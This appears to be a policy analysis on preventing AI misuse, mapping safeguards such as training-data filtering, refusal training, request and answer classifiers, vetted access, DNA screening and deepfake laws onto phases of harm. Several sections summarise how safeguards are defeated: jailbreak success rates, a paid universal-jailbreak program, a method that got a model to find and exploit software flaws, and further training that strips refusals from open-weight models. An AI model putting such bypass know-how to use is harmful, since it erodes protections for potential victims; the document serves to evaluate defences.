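The event for a single posted image ends when the image is taken down. If someone reposts it there or on another site, a new event begins. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that an investigation by the magazine Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website that June, five months after the restrictions.

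Treating the circulation of an image as repeated events, rather than one long event, allows the subject's recovery to be placed in the post-event row. Nobody can be sure of having found the last copy, so a single long event might never end. With repeated events, counseling can start after the first, even while another is under way. A platform that deletes one copy and blocks re-uploads is both ending an event and preventing the next.

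### Images that nobody else sees

A fabricated sexual image may wrong its subject as soon as someone makes it, even if nobody else ever sees it. Under the definition used here, no misuse event has happened at that point, which may seem to dismiss the wrong.

Several authorities already treat making the image as an offense or a breach in itself. Forbes and colleagues name South Korea and Australia as countries that have criminalized creating such images. The British regulator Ofcom says that creating and sharing them are both illegal, according to Newswav's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X*. An EU directive makes creating an image a crime only if it becomes accessible to many people, a requirement that AI Forensics argues against. Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that both companies had broken the law by using people's personal information to generate the images without valid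 consent. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools applies at an even earlier stage, to the tool itself. It took effect in early December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

Other duties begin when content reaches a platform. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns X's duties to keep people from encountering illegal content and to take it down quickly. The regulator opened the investigation on January 12 and had not concluded it by its October update. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case.

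The objection is right about when the wrong occurs, but the event does not need a different starting point. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that legal scholars often distinguish a wrong (an improper act) from an injury (a harmful event) and from damage (how much harm follows). The matrix sorts measures by when they act relative to the harm, not by when the wrong occurs. Measures that stop a person from making the image are already in the pre-event row, so a planner who wants to prevent the wrong can still use all of them.

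One drawback is that a count of events would miss someone who makes hundreds of these images but keeps them all private. Counting would also be hard if the event began with production, since xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images from its app and website. Haddon advised varying the grid, so a planner who cares mainly about production can draw up a second matrix that starts there.

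Private images may also spread later. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers turned one plaintiff's yearbook and homecoming photos into sexual images, which then spread online. Police who seize a phone with such images before anyone shares them are still acting in the pre-event phase.

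### Other ways of dividing a harm into stages

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and further impact. Avoidance measures make harmful use harder or less worthwhile, defense measures keep that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy measures limit the further impact. They treat changes to the model itself, such as refusal training, separately. Like Runyan, they sort measures by when they take effect. For instance, they class the threat of punishment as avoidance because it deters people beforehand, even though governments punish offenders afterwards.

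Their boundaries differ from those of the matrix. In their example of a fraudulent email, the initial harm comes when the criminal gets into the company's files. Defense therefore includes both filtering out the email before it reaches the inbox, which is pre-event in the matrix, and an employee recognizing it on arrival, which is an event measure. They count planting decoy documents on the company's servers as a remedy because the criminal already has access by then, but in the matrix it is an event measure because the intruder is still at work. Their scheme is better for judging whether an attack has succeeded, while the matrix more clearly shows what can still help once an attack has reached someone.

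Forbes and colleagues propose a simpler scheme, Prepare-Curb-Respond. "Prepare" teaches people about online harms, "Curb" limits the creation and spread of harmful content, and "Respond" covers counseling, complaints and removal. These stages do not follow Runyan's rule. Teaching someone to recognize a cloned voice falls under "Prepare", but like the smoke detector, it takes effect during the event. "Curb" combines filters that stop an image from being created with measures that slow its spread after people have seen it. The scheme is easy to explain to the public, but it can obscure how few defenses a victim has once a message arrives.

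Computer security has its own models of the stages of an attack. The best known, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, has seven steps, from reconnaissance and preparing the malicious code through delivery to the attacker's final actions. In the matrix, the event begins roughly at delivery. The kill chain divides the attacker's work much more finely, which helps defenders decide where to interrupt it. But it ends when the attacker reaches the goal, so it omits measures that the matrix counts as post-event, such as Binance's promise to cover its customers' losses.

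## Safeguards on models and access before harm

Most of developers' safeguards against misuse belong in the matrix cell for the pre-event phase and the agent. They change the model, or limit who can use it and for what, before any harmful output reaches a victim. For the people they protect, these measures are passive. A pupil whose photo a classmate wants to alter does not have to do anything, and may never learn that an image generator refused the request.

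Haddon's ten strategies help distinguish the safeguards in this cell, though some safeguards match a strategy only loosely. The hazard is a model's dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. The strategies differ in where they stop that ability from reaching a misuser.

| Safeguard | What it does | Closest of Haddon's strategies | In an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
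| Data filtering | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the training data | 1: prevent the hazard from coming into being | Survives, but users can supply the knowledge themselves |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | 3: prevent the release of an existing hazard | Users can train it away |
| Withholding a model | Keeps the model inside the company | 3: prevent the release of an existing hazard | Ends for good on release |
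| Staged release | Gives the model to a few users first | 4: change how fast or how widely it escapes | Ends for good once anyone can download the model |
| Classifiers | Check requests and answers with a separate program | 6: put up a barrier | Users can leave them out |
| Identity checks and trusted access | Give dangerous abilities only to vetted users | 5: separate the hazard from what needs protection | Do not work |

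### Filtering the training data

A model gets its knowledge from the text it trains on, so the earliest safeguard is to leave dangerous text out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms. More than 90 percent of documents passed this check and went into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, can then review the rest and identify the dangerous ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the language model and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8 percent of those in the main training phase.

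They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and gave them multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one, and did no better than chance on a harder version of the test that did not let models compare the possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

These models are small by current standards, and the questions test factual knowledge rather than the ability to guide someone through laboratory work. By August 2025 several leading developers had said they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

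Filtering also works better against some harms than others. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites evidence that it works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep some dangerous knowledge, since a model that writes good software is valuable but can also help an attacker. Filtering seems close to useless against voice cloning, because the recordings that teach a model to imitate a willing narrator also teach it to impersonate a finance director.

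Filtering is also limited because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can already find the information gains less from the model. They also suggest that this ability may benefit companies that run models on their own servers, which could connect a filtered model to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only. To go further than filtering, they added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to confuse a misuser's model. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

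### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers can instead leave the knowledge in and train the model not to share it. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the highly rated ones. Developers also attack their own models with requests designed to get past the refusals, then train the models to refuse those requests too.

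Such later training fits Haddon's third strategy (keeping the hazard from getting out) better than his seventh (changing the hazard's basic qualities, as with a roadside pole that breaks away). O'Brien and colleagues cite research suggesting that this training rarely removes an ability and mostly adds a thin layer of behavior on top, so the hazard still exists.

Determined users have repeatedly got past models' refusals. Bengio and colleagues describe a study that invited the public to attack AI models and recorded more than 60,000 successful attacks. They explain that developers struggle to specify the behavior they want precisely enough for a model to follow it in every situation.

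Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that refusal training added little protection. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and had paid outsiders to try to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a sample of those attempts, about 16 percent produced harmful answers from a model without any safety training, compared with about 14 percent from a model with refusal training. The first figure is low because many attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that they changed the meaning. Adding a separate program to check the requests cut the rate to 2 percent, and checking the answers as well cut it to 0.5 percent.

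But these were skilled people working for money, and many misusers do not try nearly as hard. The people who made sexualized images with Grok often just asked for them. Refusal training is probably most effective against such users, and other safeguards are needed to stop more determined ones.

Developers also differ greatly in how often their models refuse harmful requests. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images* (Public Health Reports, 2026) tested ten image generators and two video generators with requests for content harmful to public health, such as pictures that make smoking look cool to teenagers or show drinking during pregnancy as safe. The image generators received 1,000 requests and produced 521 potentially harmful images. The rate was 0 percent for ChatGPT and 98 percent for Reve. Of the video generators, Sora produced harmful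 content for 52 percent of requests and Flow for 30 percent.

ChatGPT's result suggests that the others could refuse much more. Some of the gap may reflect policy, because a picture of a healthy-looking person vaping is legal in most places and a company may have decided to allow it. Every request in the test had a harmful theme, so the test could not show whether a model also refuses harmless requests. An outside tester also can't easily tell whether the model itself declined a request or a separate filter blocked it.

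Refusals can also vary with the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones, but the overview gives no rates for either.

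### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that estimates whether a request or an answer is harmful. Sharma and colleagues base theirs on a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many sample requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and rephrase these samples, add known methods of attack, and train the classifiers on the results.

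One classifier checks the request before the main model answers. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, updates its estimate of harm after every word or part of a word, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold. The request classifier is a barrier, Haddon's sixth strategy. The answer classifier is closer to the shutoff valve in his fourth strategy, because some of the answer may already have reached the user.

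Lowering the threshold blocks more misuse but also more harmless requests. The first version that Anthropic tested with human attackers blocked requests very readily. About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a subject. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six. However, this version would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product.

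An improved version in the same paper reduced refusals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* after Anthropic's testers found new ways around it. The new classifiers read the request and the answer together. A first check takes very little extra compute because it reuses the main model's internal calculations. It passes the most suspicious 5.5 percent or so of traffic to a classifier that needs more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because it only passes requests on and does not refuse them.

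| Version | Result against attackers | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44 percent | Higher than the improved version's |
| Improved version (2025) | Blocked 95 percent of automated attempts, against 14 percent without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7 percent of the cost of running the model |
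| Two-stage version (2026) | One serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours | 0.05 percent | 3.5 percent of the cost of the previous classifiers |

The 3.5 percent is a share of the previous classifiers' cost, not the main model's. If those classifiers added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, as the improved version of 2025 did, the new ones add less than 1 percent. The drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent may overstate the redesign's accuracy. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own copy of the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so most of the gain came from something other than the redesign. The 0.05 percent, or one request in 2,000, counts all refusals, some of which may have been correct.

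The evidence for a gain in robustness is stronger. Per thousand attempts, the attackers found about a quarter as many serious bypasses as they had with the older design. But the questions and rewards changed between the tests, and Anthropic ran all the tests on its own systems. Expert attackers outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Two methods that had beaten the older design lowered a Claude model's score on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 32 percent with one method and 49 percent with the other.

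Partial protection is worth more against harms that require many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a weapon that takes many steps to make. Based on their most successful attacker, they assume a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten steps and the chances are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. This is only an illustration, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and the researchers also allow for partial answers. Still, it explains why they worry most about universal jailbreaks, which would work at every step.

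Fabricating an image takes only one step. If a filter on Grok had blocked 95 percent of the estimated 1.8 million sexualized images of women in those nine days, 90,000 would still have appeared. That would have been a large improvement, but each remaining image would have hurt its subject just as much.

### A wider safety margin for stronger models

By mid-2026 Anthropic had accepted many more wrongful refusals to release a stronger model. It launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it, and the user is told. This resembles Haddon's second strategy, reducing the amount of the hazard, because the user still gets help, but from a model that can do less damage.

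These substitutions occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared with the 0.05 percent in the earlier test, which counted single requests and covered only the most dangerous weapons. Outsiders in a paid program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial.

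Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company blocks requests that it knows are probably harmless. Its classifiers block anything that does not look clearly safe, which leaves a "safety margin" around the requests the company wants to stop. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers usually ends up in this margin and gets an answer of little use for an attack.

Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same and that the method had breached only the safeguards' safety margin. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but government researchers who tested the safeguards also considered them extremely strong. Anthropic trained a new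 classifier that stops this method in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Since misusers can switch models, a safeguard on the strongest one matters most for abilities that no other available model has.

Biologists experienced much of the disruption caused by the wide margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. In August, Anthropic added more detailed exceptions to the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The update did little for professional researchers because questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model.

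According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version interrupts programmers for cybersecurity reasons about 60 percent less often per session. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Readers can't work out from the 85 and 60 percent figures how many harmless requests the classifiers still block, because both are relative to baselines that Anthropic has not given for those subjects. Anthropic's safety documentation for Fable 5.1 says that its classifiers are still more likely to step in than those on the less capable Opus 5.

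### Choosing who gets access

Better classifiers cannot fully solve this problem, because the same request may come from a researcher or from someone planning an attack. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. When a request does not reveal the user's purpose, a company can consider information about the user instead.

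The simplest safeguard is to withhold the model from nearly everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. In testing, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 more widely available about two months later, once it considered its new classifiers strong enough.

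Such a delay slows the spread of the hazard, which is Haddon's fourth strategy. It gives defenders time to fix flaws before more people can find them, so it can also support measures in the host column.

Anthropic and OpenAI now release models generally but restrict access to the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted users. By November 2026, organizations could apply for the latest version of Mythos through one program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As set up for the previous version, the life sciences program loosens only the biology safeguards, so its users do not also get help with hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps Mythos users' data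 for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach what the company calls "Critical" cybersecurity risk. The standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing code to prove that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first gave full access to a small group of testers responsible for protecting important infrastructure, including the US government, but would not name the organizations, Fortune (2026) reports. It planned to extend access for defensive work through a program called Daybreak Blue. It also warned that the general version's safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

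Haddon's fifth strategy separates a hazard from the people it could hurt. Trusted access fits this strategy only roughly, because it keeps the hazard away from people who might use it to hurt others.

There is much less evidence on vetting than on classifiers. Outsiders can attack a classifier thousands of times and count the failures, but there seem to be no public figures on how many dangerous applicants these programs have admitted or how many honest ones they have rejected. Small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries may find it hardest to prove that they are legitimate. Only US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1 at launch, though Anthropic was working with the government to change that.

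Checking the identity of every ordinary user is even harder. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off the model for everyone until July 1.

Vetting also does not help if someone takes over a trusted user's account or computer, as the Binance hackers did. Trusted access therefore depends on how well approved organizations protect their systems and on whether the developer notices unusual account activity.

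### When anyone can download the model

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer's control of the servers. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within days of its launch, retrain a classifier and put the model back. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this to copies that people have already downloaded. It may publish a classifier with the model, but a misuser can run the model without it. A vetting program cannot restrict access either, because anyone can download the model.

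Refusal training stays with the model wherever it is run, but users can remove it by training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undo existing protections of this kind. Users with no bad intentions may also weaken them. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working when the researchers trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia text.

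Data filtering was much harder to undo. The filtered models stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what the other methods withstood. Training on encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge. A misuser has to teach the model something it never learned, which takes more work than training it to stop refusing.

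However, the most intensive of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the result provides little evidence about how the models would withstand a misuser with a large budget. Combining the filter with circuit breaking made the models more resistant to several attacks, and circuit breaking also made it harder for them to use dangerous information that the user supplied. None of the models withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied information.

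Someone who misuses an open-weight model loses nothing by removing a safeguard that protects other people, unlike a driver who disconnected a starter lock and mostly increased their own risk. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making sexual abuse images of children with AI.

Developers of open-weight models therefore make the important decisions before release, when they choose what to leave out of the training data and whether to release the model at all. Withholding one model gives only temporary protection if another developer releases a similar one. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones in 2025, so a safeguard on a leading closed model can keep a new ability from misusers for roughly that long. The value of that delay depends on how potential victims,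 companies and governments use it.

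## Preparing people, laws and infrastructure before harm

Potential victims, companies and governments can also prepare for misuse before it happens. Employers train staff to spot fraud, DNA suppliers check their customers, software makers fix flaws and legislators create new offenses. Many of these preparations still work against people who use an open-weight model or no AI model.

Some measures, such as fraud training, belong in the event row because they take effect only once a harmful message arrives. The pre-event host cell therefore contains little besides ways to become a harder target, such as keeping recordings of one's voice off public websites, which a finance director who gives talks can hardly do.

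### Phishing training

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and immediately give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The US health department recommends monthly exercises like these for all but small healthcare organizations.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyzed a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing message a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, people who clicked the link saw a lesson. The lesson was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or tailored to the message. The control group saw only an error page.

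On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjustment for factors such as which messages people received, their odds of clicking were 9.5 percent lower. This effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between messages. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook account, compared with 30.8 percent for one about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference for the vacation message, which 31 percent of the control group and between 30 and 32 percent of each trained group clicked on. By the end of the trial, 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once.

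The fake messages were templates from a security company. If models help fraudsters write more convincing messages, the extra clicks could easily outweigh a gain of 1.7 points.

The effect was small partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who had finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who had started one without finishing. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, because people who finished a page of tips showed no such gain. But an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish than a page of tips, so those who finished one may still have been the more careful employees.

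The hospital also requires a security course every year. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it much earlier, but there was no comparison group that hadn't taken it.

Other large trials of phishing training were also discouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun offered lessons to half of the participants at another large company. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more fake messages, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), by Lain, Jost and colleagues, found that training helped a little, but mainly as a periodic reminder of the threat. According to Ho and colleagues, employees in that study who got only an email warning of consequences did just as well as those who got training. Earlier laboratory studies had found larger benefits, but their volunteers sometimes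 spent 15 minutes on the material.

All these trials measured whether people clicked. Training might be more useful if it led employees to report suspicious messages quickly, so the company could warn everyone else. Ho and colleagues did not test this.

### Media literacy and family code words

Media literacy programs teach the public how online deception works and how to check what they see. Forbes and colleagues recommend these programs and report that Fiji has distributed more than 60,000 booklets on online safety, but they give no figures on whether the programs reduce harm. In the hospital trial, monthly reminders at work had only a small effect, which is a reason to expect little from a booklet. Teaching people to be suspicious may also do harm. Forbes and colleagues warn that growing distrust already helps people dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

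A family code word is a more specific defense against voice cloning. The family agrees on a secret word, and anyone who gets an urgent request for money from someone who sounds like a relative asks for the word before doing anything. A fraudster can clone a voice from recordings, but can't get the word from them if the family has never used it in public. Unlike media literacy, a code word doesn't require the person who answers to judge whether the voice sounds real.

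A family code word is still an active measure, because a frightened grandparent has to remember it and insist on hearing it, even if the caller claims to be hurt or short of time. A company can require staff to call back before every payment and discipline those who skip it, but a family can't enforce a code word this way. The phishing trials did not test code words, so they offer only indirect evidence about how often people would remember to use them.

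### Phishing-resistant login

Ho and colleagues suggest that organizations with limited money would probably gain more from technical protection than from training. They recommend hardware security keys and password managers. A security key is a small device that proves the user's identity to a website with a cryptographic signature. The signature works only for the web address where the user registered the key, so a fake site cannot use it to log in to the real one. A password manager fills in a password only at the address the user saved it for.

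This protection is largely passive, since the user has to carry the key but does not have to notice anything wrong with the message or the website. If the real site also accepts a typed password as a backup, though, a fraudster can ask for that instead. Ho and colleagues also mention practical difficulties in using these tools.

Secure login protects accounts only against people trying to get in as someone else. An employee who has logged in properly can still send money to a fraudster, and the second Binance engineer used their own computer to run the attackers' code. So companies also need rules for payments and for running unfamiliar files.

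### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a pathogen with a model's help may need to buy made-to-order DNA from a specialized supplier. Suppliers that screen orders check whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This check is the same whether the customer learned from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, and the public doesn't have to do anything for it to work.

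US law does not require every supplier of synthetic nucleic acids to screen its orders. The government first recommended screening in 2010. In 2024 the White House science office made it a condition of federal life sciences funding that researchers buy only from suppliers that screen, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. An executive order of May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace this framework, which left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). However, *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, says both the Biden and Trump administrations imposed the funding condition. It is therefore unclear which screening requirements currently apply to researchers with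 federal grants.

The share of the market that suppliers screen is also uncertain. ARI cites an expert estimate that 20 percent of orders go unscreened. This may be the remainder from an older estimate of 80 percent by an industry consortium whose members agree to screen. That estimate was of the members' share of the world's capacity to make DNA, not their share of orders. EBRC, a research consortium for engineering biology, reports it in *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) but calls the true percentages unknown. ARI adds that no formal oversight ensures that suppliers screen rigorously.

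Even if the 80 percent figure is right, the risk may fall by much less, because a misuser can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. Voluntary screening also puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) says that some companies skip screening to save money, including some in the United States and many abroad.

A law could remove that advantage. A bill in the US Senate, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would make screening mandatory for every supplier that sells to US customers, wherever it is based. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would also introduce audits and tests in which experts try to defeat the screening. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the bill in January 2026, and the Senate referred it to a committee. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic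 Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter.

Other governments are also considering legal duties. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets baseline expectations in Britain. British ministers were considering a change in the law in August 2026, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission has included screening in a proposal on biotechnology, according to ARI (2026).

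### Fixing software before attackers find the flaws

Attackers often enter a computer through a flaw in its software. If defenders find the flaw first, the software's maker can write a patch, and users can install it before anyone attacks. Malicious code that relies on the flaw then cannot get in, so the event never begins. AI models can help defenders search large amounts of code for flaws, but they can also help attackers do this. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start.

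After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, write a patch that does not break anything else, and get the patch onto every affected machine. Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Models like Mythos can write an attack on a known flaw quickly, so anyone who takes weeks to install a patch may be exposed for most of that time. Automatic updates make patching passive for the user, but they are harder to use in hospitals and factories, where restarting a machine at the wrong moment can cause harm.

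Some weaknesses are in shared standards, which take longer to change than a single program because every organization that relies on the old standard has to replace it. The systems those organizations exchange data with usually have to change too. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

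### Removing "nudify" tools from app stores and advertising

A pupil who wants to make a sexual image of a classmate first has to find a tool. App stores and advertising networks can make these tools harder to find by rejecting apps and advertisements that offer to undress people in photos. A developer can describe such an app as an ordinary photo editor, so a store has to test the app as well as read its description.

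After a store removes a tool, its maker can still offer it on a website, and people with some technical skill can run an open-weight image generator on their own computers. Removal probably works best against people who act on impulse or who would never have thought of making such an image without an advertisement. The surge of Grok images suggests that convenience matters, since other tools could already make such images but Grok was inside a social network people already used.

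Rules against fraudulent advertising may not cover nudify apps, because an advertisement that accurately describes what the app does might not count as deceptive. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a US bill that would require procedures to verify advertisers' identities, detect deceptive advertisements and let users report them. The identity checks could still help the authorities find the maker of a nudify app.

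### Offenses for misusers and toolmakers

Criminal law can target either making a sexual deepfake or sharing it. South Korea, Australia and Britain punish making one, while the EU directive requires that the image become accessible to many people. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on May 19, 2025 (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2025), makes it a crime to publish one. A law against making the image lets police act before anyone else sees it. When only publishing is an offense, they usually have to wait until the event has begun, although the threat of punishment may deter people earlier.

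Fraud using a cloned voice is already illegal. The proposed AI Fraud Accountability Act would add a specific US offense of using technology to impersonate a real or imaginary person with intent to defraud. Steptoe's 2026 tracker lists it as introduced but not passed. The bill also provides for cooperation with foreign police, which may matter more than the new offense when the fraudster is abroad.

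Banning the tools comes closest to Haddon's first strategy, preventing the hazard from coming into being. A ban like the EU's on nudification tools lets authorities pursue one maker instead of thousands of users, and it gives app stores a clear reason to reject the product. Such a ban is easier to apply to an app advertised for nudification than to a general-purpose image generator, which has many legitimate uses.

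We have little evidence on whether these laws deter anyone. Forbes and colleagues cite no study showing that people made fewer sexual deepfakes after South Korea and Australia criminalized them. The EU's ban is only days old, so nobody can know its effect yet. Deterrence would also be difficult to measure, because many of the images stay on private devices, and a rise in police reports could mean that more people were making images or that more victims were coming forward.

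The deterrent effect of a law probably depends on the misuser. A pupil who thinks of a fake image as a joke may stop on learning that it is a crime. A fraudster who works anonymously from another country has less to fear. Well-publicized enforcement helped raise seat belt use, but police can see an unbelted driver from the roadside, and it is harder to detect someone making fake images at home.

### US bills on releasing models

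Laws can also determine whether a developer may release a model. The US government already influences releases without a binding statute. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office, describes an executive order that set up voluntary reviews before release. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In August, Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators criticized the oversight as unpredictable and its standards as opaque.

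Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates the model | Main rule on release | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |
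| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | The developer needs approval before release | Introduced on December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally and before release. It is the only one with a Republican backer. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, though such actions are not misuse.

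Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would apply almost immediately. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by a year or less, an ability that only the leading closed models have when the act passes could appear in downloadable models before most of the rules apply.

These bills also focus on much larger harms than the deepfake laws do. The July text of Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The Binance theft was large enough to pass that threshold, but a fabricated image of a pupil or an ordinary payment fraud would fall below it. That version also required developers to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time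 they released it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

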